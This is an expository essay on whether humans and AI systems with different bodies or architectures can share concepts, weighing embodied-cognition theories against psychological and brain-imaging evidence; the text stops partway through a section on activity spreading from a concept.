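# Do differently built minds have different concepts? Processing, embodiment and the comparison of human and artificial cognition

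## What is a concept, and when do two thinkers have the same one?

A concept is a mental representation of a category, a property or a thing, such as dogs, redness or Paris. A thinker can combine concepts to form thoughts. People use concepts to recognize things, draw conclusions about them and talk about them. Some theorists of embodied cognition, a movement in psychology and philosophy that stresses the body's role in thinking, argue that a concept consists partly of the processing involved in using it. If so, thinkers with different bodies or differently organized brains have different concepts, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that solves human problems differently from people does not think with human concepts, even if its answers look human.

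Whether that conclusion holds depends on what it takes for two thinkers to have the same concept, and there is no settled test for this. In a doctoral thesis on the problem, Valente found little consensus about what it is for two people, or one person at two different times, to share a concept. This is partly because researchers use the word "concept" to mean more than one thing.

### Concepts and bodies of knowledge

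Suppose a woman wakes with raised, itchy welts on her arms and thinks that she has hives. She has put the welts in a category. She infers that they will probably fade and that an antihistamine may help. She can also use the concept in new thoughts, such as that her brother's parrot cannot get hives. The encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) treats this last ability as central and describes concepts as the elements that people recombine in deliberate thinking. Many theorists make this ability a condition of having concepts, called the *generality constraint*. Under this condition, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji. The constraint excludes some representations that sort the world into kinds. For example, English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds *r* and *l*, but a listener can do that without any representation of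 *r* that they could use in deliberate thought. Reliable sorting therefore does not prove that a person or a machine has a concept.

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, physical states of the thinker that stand for something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do so because representations that can be combined would explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts and how a process in a brain can also be rational. Critics reply that a person can believe or want something while no such representation is active.

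Psychologists often mean something richer by the word. *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (Machery, 2010) describes a concept as a body of information about something, stored in a person's long-term memory and used by default whatever the task. Someone who reads that a cheetah can outrun a man agrees at once, because the default information about cheetahs comes to mind without what the person knows about newborn or arthritic ones. This default information comes in at least three kinds. A *prototype* is a statistical summary of what members of a category are usually like. *Exemplars* are memories of particular members, such as the hives that the woman's sister had after eating prawns. A *theory* is causal knowledge, for instance that cells in the skin release histamine, which raises the welts. Machery argues that people have all three for most categories, that different mental processes use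 them, and that they have too little in common for "concept" to be a useful scientific term.

Philosophers usually use "concept" to mean whatever enables a person to have beliefs and desires about a thing at all. Machery thinks philosophers and psychologists are talking about different things, and that many of their quarrels are empty. O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak (2024), in *Concepts are Containers*, think this goes too far. People call a DVD boring when they mean the film on it, and tick a DVD on a list when they mean its title, but nobody thinks there are two kinds of DVD. They argue that a concept is similarly a container for knowledge about one category, and that psychologists talk about its contents while philosophers talk about its label.

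Shea offers a plainer solution, keeping "concept" for the representation and using "conception" for the information that a thinker connects with it (beliefs, examples, typical features). The pet fish example shows why the two need separate names. People think of a typical pet as something like a dog and a typical fish as something like a salmon, but they think of a typical pet fish as more like a goldfish. The concepts *pet* and *fish* combine easily, but their typical features do not combine in any simple way.

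### Reference, conception and cognitive significance

The woman goes to a doctor, and now both of them are thinking about hives. Their concepts of hives could be the same or different in several respects.

*Reference* is what a concept picks out in the world, and here both are thinking about the same skin condition. A thinker can refer to something while knowing little about it. In an example Shea takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man believes that arthritis can occur in muscles. His concept still refers to arthritis, an inflammation of the joints, so a doctor can tell him he is wrong about arthritis rather than conclude that he means some other ailment. On most current philosophical theories, reference depends on relations between the thinker and the world, such as which things have shaped the thinker's use of the concept. Two thinkers with exactly the same inner workings could then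 refer to different substances, if one lived around water and the other around a different substance that seemed just like it.

Their *conceptions* differ a lot. The doctor's includes a list of drugs that cause hives and memories of several hundred earlier patients, while the woman's includes how the itch feels at three in the morning. Such differences are ordinary. Machery notes that when psychologists ask people how typical various items are of a category, different people's ratings correlate at only about 0.5, while one person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.8. A gap between a machine's conception and a person's therefore tells us little until we compare it with the gap between two people.

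Two concepts have the same *cognitive significance* for a thinker when it is obvious to her, without further inquiry, that they pick out the same thing. Suppose a patient who believes she has hives gets a letter from her doctor that mentions "urticaria". This is the medical name for hives, but she does not know that, so she wonders whether she has urticaria as well. *Hives* and *urticaria* refer to the same illness, but they have the same cognitive significance only for the doctor. The definition concerns a single thinker, and extending it to two people takes some care, though it is easy to recognize cases where their concepts fail to match. If the doctor phones to say that the urticaria will soon clear, the patient may think she is hearing about a second illness.

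According to Machery, two pieces of information in one person's mind belong to different concepts if using one does not make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgments and the person treats neither as overriding the other. The patient's two concepts are distinct by the first test, since thinking "hives" brings nothing about urticaria to mind. Machery proposes no test for whether two people have the same concept. He doubts that psychology needs one, because sharing a concept seems to explain nothing there.

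### Why concepts have to be shareable

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's *publicity requirement* is that different people must be able to have the same concept. *Are Concepts Public?* (Lalumera, 2005) reconstructs two arguments for it. The first concerns psychology, which explains behaviour through generalizations about what people believe and want, such as that thirsty people look for water. If each person had a private concept of water, no two people would share the desire for water, and the generalization would apply to only one person. The second concerns language. Words express concepts, so if two speakers' concepts differ, the sentence "thirsty people look for water" means something different when each of them says it. Jesse Prinz rejects Fodor's view that most concepts have no inner structure, but he gives the same two reasons for wanting concepts to be shareable, according to *Furnishing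 the Mind* (2006), a critical notice of Prinz's book of that name.

Readings of publicity differ in how much two people must share to have the same concept. Lalumera uses the term "cognitive content" for whatever can distinguish two concepts of the same thing, which covers both cognitive significance and conception. The strictest reading requires identical reference and identical cognitive content. A middle reading requires the same reference and similar cognitive content, and a loose one requires only the same reference. The doctor and the patient share a concept on the loose reading and arguably on the middle one, but not on the strict one. Fodor needs the strict reading because he wants to rule out every theory that builds concepts from a person's knowledge, and no two people know exactly the same things. On his own theory, a concept's reference determines which concept it is, at least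 if we set aside differences like the one between "hives" and "urticaria", so anyone who can think about hives has the same concept of them as everyone else.

Andy Clark and Prinz answer that similar concepts are enough. We can explain why people with bad backs go to chiropractors without assuming that their concepts match perfectly. Fodor had already objected to this kind of answer. Suppose that two people's concepts of hives are similar because they share most of their beliefs about hives. Either those shared beliefs are the same, in which case some concepts are identical after all, or they are merely similar, in which case that similarity still has to be explained. Lalumera replies that the overlap need not consist of beliefs, because two people can share stored images, percepts and simple features that are not themselves concepts.

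This stops the regress, but it creates a problem when the comparison extends beyond human beings. People can count on common percepts because they have much the same eyes and skin, but a thinker with different sense organs, or none, can't count on sharing those percepts.

Lalumera also argues that shared reference is enough for communication to begin, and that conversation then brings people's conceptions closer together. The telephone call about urticaria is a partial counterexample, since the two parties refer to the same condition and still misunderstand each other, but one question from the patient would clear up the misunderstanding.

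### Task, algorithm, architecture and substrate

People and machines also differ in how they work, which can be described at several levels. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, argued that scientists need four nearly independent levels of description to understand a nervous system: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. The version that became standard has three. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the *computational* level as the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the *algorithmic* level as the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the *implementation* level as their physical realization. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, give Marr's example of a cash register. Its computational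 level is the theory of addition, its algorithm adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine, and its implementation is wires and transistors.

The older four-way division is more useful for comparing people with AI systems, because "implementation" covers both a system's *architecture* (the organization of its parts and the operations they can perform) and its *substrate* (the physical material). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, illustrates implementation with Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person who sorts index cards by hand. The card-sorting example can illustrate all four levels.

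| Level | Question | Example: a box of index cards |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What problem does the system solve? | Put the cards in alphabetical order |
| Algorithm | By what steps? | Slot in one card at a time, or sort two half-boxes and merge them |
| Architecture | Which parts, and what can they do? | A pair of hands and eyes that compare two cards; a processor with a memory |
| Substrate | What is the material? | Flesh and bone; silicon |

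Sorting 1,000 shuffled cards takes about 250,000 comparisons by slotting in one card at a time, but about 9,000 by repeated halving and merging. Doubling the number of cards roughly quadruples the work for the first method and only a little more than doubles it for the second. An observer could therefore tell which method a hidden sorter was using by timing it. The way a system uses a concept can show similar differences. A concept's *processing profile* is the characteristic steps, resources, speeds and errors with which a system uses it. For example, the doctor recognizes hives at a glance, while the patient compares her arm with one photograph after another.

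*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists systematic errors and similarity judgments among the clues psychologists use to infer the steps inside a mind. These inferences can be wrong. *Whither symbols* argues that much of the behavioural evidence that people use symbol-manipulating algorithms has lost its force, because modern neural networks behave in similar ways.

Which of the levels matter to having a mental state? According to *functionalism*, a mental state is defined by its causal role (what brings it about and what it leads to), and the material is irrelevant. The concept of hives would be whatever state the sight of welts and the word "hives" tend to activate, and that leads to thoughts of itching and antihistamines. Functionalism allows for *multiple realization*, the occurrence of one mental kind in physically different systems, in the way that the sorting example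 does. It does not require anything non-physical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor maintained throughout his career that everything real is either physical or depends on what is physical.

Functionalism, then, rules out substrate as a condition for having a concept, but it rules out little else, because a causal role can be specified coarsely or finely. A coarse role covers only inputs and outputs, while a finer one includes the steps in between, perhaps with their timing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes these as a behavioural and a "computational functional" level, and divides Marr's implementational level into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of the living organism, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings. A functionalist who included that coupling in a concept's role would have to deny the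 concept to a system without a body, but one who counted only inputs and outputs would not.

### Modal and amodal representation

The embodied argument needs a claim about what a concept consists of. A *modal* representation reuses the systems for perceiving, moving and feeling. On modal theories, as Khalidi (2023) explains them in *Concepts*, thinking about hives partly re-creates the states that go with having them, such as a faint image of welts, a trace of the itch and an urge to scratch. An *amodal* representation is arbitrarily related to what it represents, just as the word "hives" neither looks nor feels like hives. Khalidi warns that when modal theorists write "amodal" they often mean "multimodal", a combination of several senses. He also doubts that re-created percepts are enough to explain concepts, since it is hard to see how they would express a thought such as *if it is red,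 it is probably ripe*.

Modal theories make the publicity requirement harder to meet. If concepts were mental images, as some earlier philosophers believed, someone who had learned about dogs from rottweilers and someone who had learned about them from chihuahuas would have different concepts of a dog. In *Furnishing the Mind*, Prinz defends a modal theory with a more forgiving criterion. Two people's perceptual representations are of the same type if they respond to the same sets of appearances, and similar to the degree that those sets overlap. He considers neurophysiology as a criterion and rejects it. So even a theory that makes concepts out of perception need not tie them to neurons, and a machine with a camera might in principle share concepts with people, though this would be harder for a machine that has received only text.

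### What a neural network has in place of a concept

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. When an item is fed in, each layer produces a list of activations, called an *activation vector*, which is the network's representation of the item at that layer. In a made-up layer of three units, *hives* might produce (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), *eczema* (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and *bicycle* (0.1, 0.9, 0.0). The straight-line distance from *hives* to *eczema* is about 0.14, and from *hives* to *bicycle* 1.2. Real layers often have thousands of units, but distance is calculated in the same way.

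A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and many current models also take in images. Shea suggests that such networks probably represent words as vectors, or points in a space, positioned according to which other words they appear with. The layout sometimes mirrors relations in the world, such as those among colours. This doesn't settle whether the vectors are concepts, or whether, as some philosophers argue, a chatbot could acquire the human concept of a headache simply by using the word with people who have headaches.

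The last comparison is between the patient and a language model that answers her questions about hives. They differ in substrate and architecture, and almost certainly in algorithm. The model can recite the dermatology textbooks but has no skin to itch, so their conceptions of hives overlap only in part. Yet both may refer to the same condition. The model may also process "hives" and "urticaria" interchangeably, while the patient does not. Which of these differences, if any, means that they have different concepts?

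## Why would a different body or architecture mean different concepts?

One possible answer is that the patient and the language model have different concepts of hives because only the patient has a body. This answer relies on a thesis that the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro calls *Conceptualization*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, the thesis is that the properties of an organism's body limit the concepts it can acquire, so organisms with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently.

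Conceptualization is the claim that creatures with different bodies have different concepts. It goes beyond two undisputed points, that a person needs a living body to think and that creatures with different bodies learn different things. A bat that hunts moths by echo and a person who sees them around a lamp have very different conceptions of a moth, if bats have conceptions at all. If conceptualization is right, their concepts of a moth differ too.

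### Bodily experience and metaphor

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson begin with how people learn unfamiliar concepts by comparison. An adult explaining an election to a child may compare it to a race, in which the candidates are runners who can start too fast, trip each other up or lose gracefully. The comparison works because the child already has the concept of a race. Since each comparison needs an earlier concept to build on, people must get some basic concepts by other means. Lakoff and Johnson think these come from moving a human body around. Almost every movement a person makes changes, maintains or depends on her up-down orientation, so she gets the concept *up* directly from experience.

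People then extend the basic concepts to abstract subjects through metaphor. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, list English expressions that describe amounts, power and mood in terms of height. Incomes rise, a person in control is on top of the situation, and a cheerful person feels up. They trace each metaphor to a different experience. A pile gets higher as someone adds to it, the winner of a fight usually ends up above the loser, and happy people tend to stand erect. An undecided matter is "up in the air" because a floating object is harder to locate and reach than one on the ground. If people understand quantity, power and knowledge through metaphors like these, even their abstract concepts reflect the experience of having an upright body.

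Bodily experience may also shape how people reason. Johnson later wrote in The Philosophers' Magazine that infants who play with nesting cups and boxes learn that whatever is in the inner container is also in the outer one. Adults often think of categories as containers, so they can use the same rule to work out that if dogs are mammals and mammals are animals, then dogs are animals.

Lakoff and Johnson's best-known example concerns *front* and *back*. People see forwards, usually walk forwards and deal with one another face to face. Lakoff and Johnson argue in *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of their 1999 book *Philosophy in the Flesh*, that people project this arrangement onto other things. The front of a television is the side people face when they use it, and the front of a car is the end that normally goes first. A tree has no front of its own, so English speakers give it one that faces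 them, while speakers of Hausa, a West African language, give it one that faces away. Lakoff and Johnson conclude that these concepts make sense only for beings with fronts and backs. If all the beings on a planet were uniform, stationary spheres that floated in some medium and perceived equally in all directions, none would have the concept *front*.

No such beings exist, so nobody can test the claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it entirely speculative. The thought experiment also changes the spheres' environment as well as their bodies. No creature on their planet has a front, so they have no examples to learn from. People don't have dorsal fins, but they have the concept of a dorsal fin because they have seen fish. A sphere that watched people walk about might learn the concept *front* in the same way. Lakoff and Johnson could reply that the sphere would acquire a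 different concept because it has never had a front to use. But that reply assumes that a thinker's bodily use of a concept helps determine which concept it is, which is what the example was supposed to support.

Colour is a better example for Lakoff and Johnson. The human retina has three kinds of colour-sensitive cone, and the brain combines their signals. Two surfaces that reflect different mixtures of light can therefore look the same red, and a creature with different receptors might put them in separate categories. Lakoff and Johnson add that some reds are central and others, such as purplish red, are peripheral because of how neurons respond, not because of anything in the surfaces. In this case the body affects which things a thinker groups together, so it may affect reference as well as conception.

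They also think the architecture of the brain determines what concepts a person has. Every human concept is embodied in the trivial sense that neurons realize it. In their stronger sense, an embodied concept is a neural structure that is part of the brain's sensory and motor systems or uses them. In 1999 they acknowledged that they had no strong evidence from brain scans that abstract reasoning works this way, and relied instead on computer models showing that it could. Srini Narayanan built a model of how the brain controls movement, with stages for getting ready, starting, carrying on, stopping or resuming, and checking whether the goal has been reached. When metaphors were added to link movement to economics, the same model could draw appropriate inferences from news reports that described countries as falling into recession or pulling each other out.

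Narayanan's model supports the claim that machinery for movement can also process concepts. But the model was a computer program with no muscles, so it could do this because of how it was organized. Lakoff and Johnson see their view as incompatible with the theory that thinking is computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers their reasons weak, because a metaphor applies part of one concept's content to another, and computational theories describe how a system processes mental states according to their content.

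### Perceptual symbol systems

Metaphor may also explain less than Lakoff and Johnson need it to. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Barsalou (1999) objects that a person who knows only that anger is like hot liquid bursting out of a container hardly has a concept of anger. She needs some direct knowledge of anger before she can understand the metaphor. If metaphors only elaborate on abstract concepts, they need not make those concepts depend much on the body. Barsalou instead derives the body's influence from the way the brain stores knowledge.

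His theory is modal. When someone looks at a car, groups of neurons in the sensory and motor areas of her brain become active. Her attention selects part of this activity, such as the part that represents the shape of a door, and largely filters out the rest, such as the paintwork. Her long-term memory keeps a record of the selected part, which Barsalou calls a *perceptual symbol*. This is a pattern of neural activity and need not produce a conscious image, so the theory can also apply to people with little or no mental imagery. A perceptual symbol leaves out most of the detail. For example, some neurons may respond to stripes however many there are, and a record of their activity would represent a tiger as striped without specifying how many stripes it has.

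As a person walks round a car, looks under the bonnet and presses the accelerator, her memory links the records of these experiences by place and time. When she meets a second car, she remembers the first, and new records of doors and wheels join the old ones. Eventually she has what Barsalou calls a *simulator*, an organized store of records that can partly re-create the experience of a car when no car is present. She thinks about cars by running the simulator, which reactivates some of the sensory and motor areas that were active during the original experiences, always incompletely and often with distortions.

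Barsalou identifies concepts with simulators. He defines a concept as the knowledge *and the accompanying processes* that allow someone to represent a kind of thing. A person who imagines a taxi in the morning and a racing car in the evening uses the same concept both times, because one simulator produces both simulations. She recognizes a new object as a car if that simulator can produce a good enough match for it. She can also combine simulators to imagine things she has never seen, so simulators can be recombined in the way Shea treats as central to concepts.

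Abstract concepts are harder for a theory of this kind to explain, so Barsalou includes records of a person's emotions and mental operations. Suppose someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud. She simulates the scene, looks out of the window and finds that the simulation matches what she sees. After many such experiences she can simulate a successful match, which is Barsalou's account of one everyday sense of *true*.

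Barsalou also has an answer to Khalidi's question of how re-created percepts could express a thought such as *if it is red, it is probably ripe*. His example is the inference that if a computer is a Macintosh, it has a mouse. Someone who has nearly always seen Macintoshes with a mouse finds it easier to simulate one with a mouse than one without, and this difference in ease affects how compelling the inference is. The same could be true of red fruit. Barsalou concedes that showing how simulators could represent truth is not evidence that people represent it that way. He cites behavioural and brain studies in support of the theory as a whole, though other psychologists dispute what such studies show.

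### Variable embodiment

If concepts are simulators, a thinker's senses affect what her concepts mean. Barsalou calls this principle *variable embodiment* and explains it by comparing the word "CUP" with a simple picture of a cup. Tilting the word does not change what it refers to, but tilting the picture suggests that the cup has tipped over, and separating the handle from the rest suggests that the handle has broken off. Amodal symbols are like the word, so any physical system can carry them as long as it preserves their links to the world and to one another. Perceptual symbols are like the picture in that their form affects their meaning, and that form depends on the perceptual system that produced them. Thinkers with different perceptual systems may therefore develop concepts that differ in content and perhaps even in what they refer to.

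The comparison shows that the format of a representation can matter, but not that the material does, since a picture of a cup tilts in the same way on paper and on a screen. Barsalou presents variable embodiment as an alternative to functionalism, but a functionalist can include the format, and even the thinker's connections to her senses, in a concept's causal role. The principle therefore leaves open whether a silicon system with humanlike senses could have human concepts.

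Variable embodiment also applies to differences between people. Even people with normal colour vision discriminate colours slightly differently, so each person's simulator for yellow represents yellow as that person sees it. Barsalou thinks this is useful because it helps each person find yellow things, such as bananas in a shop. But he argues that most people have roughly the same mechanisms for perceiving colour, and therefore roughly the same conceptual representations of it. A shared physical world and a shared culture also make people's simulators more alike. Lakoff (1999), in an interview titled *Philosophy in the Flesh*, similarly says that human bodies differ but have a great deal in common, and that these common features tend to structure the conventional parts of people's concepts. Such similarity is enough for the middle reading of the publicity requirement, under which people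 need only share similar cognitive content. Barsalou expects bigger differences between species, and he expects an infant's concepts to change as its body and senses develop.

He then applies the principle to computers. Ordinary digital computers are amodal systems, in which a string such as 1011 might stand for the press of a particular key. He thinks many neural networks are amodal too, because their training begins with small random weights, so the pattern of activation that comes to represent a given input is arbitrary. He makes an exception for networks that use the same connections for perceiving and for thinking.

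A computer could nevertheless run a perceptual symbol system. Its perceptual states would be the states of the devices that connect it to the world, such as a camera. The computer would select part of such a state, store it, link it to related memories and later re-create it in the device itself, without using a separate central processor. Because those devices differ so much from human senses and limbs, Barsalou expects the resulting system to be distinctly nonhuman. He concludes that computers should not be able to implement a human conceptual system, because they lack the sensory and motor systems that human concepts require. He thinks a close match will require artefacts that are "much more biological in nature".

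This conclusion is stronger than Barsalou's argument supports. He treats sameness of concepts as a matter of degree when he compares people, but rules it out entirely for computers. If a person with slightly unusual colour vision has roughly the usual concept of yellow, then a robot might come close to it too, provided its camera had three colour sensors tuned like human cones and it processed their signals in a similar way. Barsalou offers no measure of how similar two perceptual systems have to be. His conclusion is better supported for a system with no sensors, such as a language model that has received only text.

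Barsalou's theory also gives more reason to expect differences in some concepts than in others. He explains one everyday sense of *or* with the example of a person who remembers that something stood between a tree and a barn, but not what it was. She imagines a horse there, then a cow, then a horse again, and says that there was a horse or a cow. The word *or* expresses the alternation between the two simulations. A machine with very different senses would imagine a different-looking horse and cow, but it could alternate between them in the same way. So even on Barsalou's theory, a computer that couldn't share the human concept *yellow* might share *or*.

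### Constraints on minds

In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) asks a broader question about whole minds. He tests two theses that many philosophers accept, each against a rival. The *multiple realizability thesis* is that physically very different systems could have minds like ours, and its rival, the *mental constraint thesis*, is that few kinds of system could. The *separability thesis* is that a humanlike mind could exist in a body quite unlike a human one. Its rival, the *embodied mind thesis*, is that a mind reflects the particular body it belongs to. Shapiro draws on neuroscience, evolutionary theory and research on embodied cognition to conclude that multiple realizability is much less obvious than philosophers assume, and that there is even stronger reason to give up separability.

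The mental constraint thesis could support either the view that machines think as people do or the view that they don't. If only a few kinds of architecture can produce humanlike thinking, a machine with a very different architecture probably does not think as people do. But if a machine matches people across a wide range of tasks, including in the errors it makes, the thesis gives us some reason to expect that its organization resembles that of the human brain, at least at some level of description.

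Shapiro (2019), in *Flesh matters*, distinguishes two ways the body might be important to cognition. It might be a computational resource within a larger cognitive system, as when a child counts on her fingers. Or it might constrain cognition, so that organisms with different bodies think differently. Shapiro finds the second possibility more interesting. He also argues that the body's importance does not depend on showing that it is a *constituent* (literally a part) of cognition.

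The decimal system may be an example of the body influencing a concept without constituting it. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, but fingers are not part of the decimal system, and a machine without them can use it. Shapiro's position is easier to defend than the claim that the body is part of the mind, but it gives less support to the claim that machines lack human concepts. If a human body merely makes certain concepts easy to acquire, a system without one might still acquire them in another way. Only a strict constraint, which made a concept impossible to acquire without the right body, would rule this out.

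### The general argument

We can combine these ideas into one argument that covers architecture as well as bodies, though none of these authors puts it in exactly the form below.

1. Processing profiles individuate concepts: two systems have the same concept only if they use it with the same processing profile.
2. Systems with different bodies or architectures have different processing profiles.
3. Therefore, systems with different bodies or architectures have different concepts.
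4. AI systems have different architectures from people, and different bodies or none.
5. Therefore, AI systems do not have human concepts.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Barsalou defines a concept as including the processes that go with the knowledge, which supports the premise that processing profiles individuate concepts. Variable embodiment supports the premise that differently built systems have different profiles.

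How a system processes a concept also matters independently of any theory of embodiment, because it affects what the system will do in cases that nobody has tried yet. Suppose two students learn to recognize hives from the same photographs, all of patients with pale skin. One student looks for raised patches and the other for redness. They give the same answer for every photograph in the course, but start to disagree when they see patients with dark skin, on which redness is harder to see. Two systems that agree on every item in a test may likewise be applying different concepts.

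Both main premises are ambiguous, however. First, processing might *constitute* a concept or only *shape* it. Lakoff and Johnson usually write that the body shapes concepts, and their definition of an embodied concept covers both structures that are part of the sensory and motor systems and structures that only use them. If processing only shapes how a concept develops, two systems can arrive at the same concept by different routes, just as one person learns what hives are by having them and another from a textbook. The argument therefore requires at least that processing constitutes concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics deny this. They hold, for example, that information about how to grasp a pan is part of a person's conception of pans but not of the concept *pan*.

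It is also unclear how alike two profiles must be to count as the same. If any difference makes them distinct, no two people share a concept, and a person loses her old concept of a car whenever she sees a new model. That would defeat the purpose of the publicity requirement. If only relevant differences count, someone has to say which ones are relevant, and both premises have to use the same standard. Differently built systems obviously differ in some respect, such as speed, but it is much less obvious that they always differ in a respect that matters to which concept they have. The argument looks more convincing than it is if we count only relevant differences when accepting the premise about individuation, but count any difference when accepting the premise about differently built systems.

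Finally, the argument treats bodies and architectures together, but the examples above depend on them to different degrees. The concept *front* depends mainly on the shape of the body and how it moves, *red* depends on receptors and the circuits behind them, and Narayanan's model depends only on how a control system is organized. Clark, in *Pressing the Flesh*, finds a similar tension within embodied cognition, between work that treats the fine details of a creature's body as decisive and work that gives the body, brain and world equal roles. The distinction matters for machines, because a robot with a humanlike body and a language model controlling it might have the human concept *front* if the body is what counts, but probably does not if the whole architecture counts.

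Systems with different architectures can still have the same processing profile. For example, a person and a computer can both sort index cards by repeatedly halving the stack and merging the sorted parts. The computer is far faster, but both go through the same steps.

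## Does human evidence show that sensory and motor processing is part of a concept?

The general argument depends on processing being part of a concept, and psychologists have tested this in two ways. They have looked for sensory and motor processing when people use ordinary concepts such as *throw* or *red*, and they have studied whether people who lack the relevant sense or limb also lack the concept.

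### Effects on response times

People can grasp a pan by its handle, and psychologists call such possibilities for action *affordances*. In *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions*, Tucker and Ellis (1998) showed people photographs of graspable objects and asked them to press a key with one hand if the object was upright and with the other if it was upside down. The handle pointed left or right, which was irrelevant to the task, but people responded faster when it pointed towards the hand they had to use. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically prepares parts of the action of grasping it, even in someone who does not intend to pick it up.

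The *Simon effect* could also explain this finding. People respond faster with the right hand to almost anything on the right, even when its position is irrelevant, and a handle sticks out to one side. Tucker and Ellis tried to rule this out by having people respond with two fingers of one hand, so that a readiness to grasp with the left or right hand should make no difference. The result was ambiguous, because the handle had a significant effect on median response times but not on means. *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?* (Warman, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment with silhouettes of teapots, in which people were faster on the side of the spout, which stuck out further than the handle.

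Warman and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 68 people judged whether each of 20 objects was upright while looking at the centre of the screen. They took 623 milliseconds on average whether or not the handle pointed towards the responding hand. In the other, another 68 people looked at a point above or below the object. When the object was in the lower half of their visual field, they took about 636 milliseconds if the handle matched the hand and 650 if it did not. In the upper half there was no significant difference. People handle most things in the lower half of their visual field, so the motor system may be responsible, but Warman and colleagues call their explanations speculative. They cite a meta-analysis that put the average handle effect at only 10 milliseconds. In a *Corrigendum* to an article on the effect, Scerrati, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2021) list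 several earlier tests that found no effect or a reversed one.

We would learn little about concepts from even a large and reliable handle effect, because the people in these experiments are looking at a pan. A concept is what lets someone think about pans when none are in the room. Experiments with language come closer to testing this ability.

In the best-known of these, Glenberg and Kaschak (2002) asked people whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described movement away, such as "You handed Art the pen". People answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body. In the first experiment, with 35 people, answers were faster when the two directions matched. The effect was 155 milliseconds, and the average response time was about 1,766 milliseconds. Many researchers took this *action-sentence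 compatibility effect* to show that people understand a sentence about handing over a pen partly by simulating the movement.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with 1,278 people in the final analysis. Glenberg was also one of the authors. Participants heard a sentence while they held down a key in the middle of a keyboard turned sideways, and if it made sense they let go and pressed a key nearer to the body or further away. The researchers measured how long people took to let go. These are the average times in milliseconds for the 903 native speakers of English:

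| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentence describes movement towards the body** | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| **Sentence describes movement away** | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The average time was 1,935 milliseconds whether the directions matched or not. Before collecting data, Morey and colleagues decided to treat an effect below 2.5% as negligible. The original effect was about 9%, and theirs was almost certainly within 0.6% of zero. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

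This was one version of one task, and Morey and colleagues point out that it does not bear directly on brain imaging or on experiments with different methods. But it removes evidence that many people considered important. Some also doubted that the effect, even if real, had been interpreted correctly. According to *Sentence-based mental simulations*, a person who has just read "to you" may be responding to those last words and not to the meaning of the whole sentence. Work on the effect continues, and *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* describes it as unstable, particularly for sentences about a third person's actions.

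Other tasks depend less on the direction of a movement. Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003) found that people were quicker to confirm that leaves rustle if they had just confirmed that blenders make a noise than if they had just confirmed that cranberries are tart. Switching from one sense to another seems to take time, even when there is nothing to hear or taste.

In *Visual interference disrupts visual knowledge*, Edmiston and Lupyan (2017) tried to disrupt sensory processing by showing people distracting visual patterns while asking them about familiar things. The patterns made people worse at answering questions about how things look, but did not have the same effect on questions about other facts. This is better evidence than a difference in speed between matching and mismatching movements, because it suggests that people need their visual system to retrieve some of what they know.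 But they had trouble retrieving only information about appearance, and someone who briefly can't recall the shape of an alligator's snout is still thinking about alligators. The experiment therefore shows that visual processing contributes to a person's conception of alligators, but leaves open whether it is part of the concept.

### Brain imaging and stimulation

Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004) scanned people's brains while they read verbs for actions of the face, arm or leg, such as *lick*, *pick* and *kick*. The motor system has separate areas for different body parts, and the verbs activated areas close to or overlapping those active when the same people moved the tongue, fingers or feet. Kiefer and colleagues (2008) found a similar result for hearing. Words for things with characteristic sounds, such as *telephone*, activated an area that also responds to real sounds, and electrical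 recordings differed between these words and others about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared.

A scan can show that a brain area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on that activity. Pulvermüller and colleagues (2005) therefore used magnetic pulses to stimulate the motor areas for the arm or the leg while people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Stimulating the arm area changed how quickly people recognized words for arm actions relative to words for leg actions, and stimulating the leg area had the opposite effect. Sham stimulation produced no such difference. Activity in the motor system can therefore influence how people process action words.

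Several studies also found that the motor response to an action verb disappears when the verb is part of an idiom or a metaphor. This is some evidence against the theory that motor activity is part of a verb's meaning, although *kick* arguably has a different meaning in "kick the bucket". Critics add that the active areas are sometimes next to, rather than in, the areas used for perceiving or moving. For colour words, for instance, the shared activity is in front of the areas that do most of the early processing of colour.

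### Activity that spreads from a concept

Reading about hives makes some people itch. The itch may be part of thinking about hives, or the thought may come first and cause the itch, just as thinking about an exam can make someone feel sick without the sickness being part of the concept *exam*.

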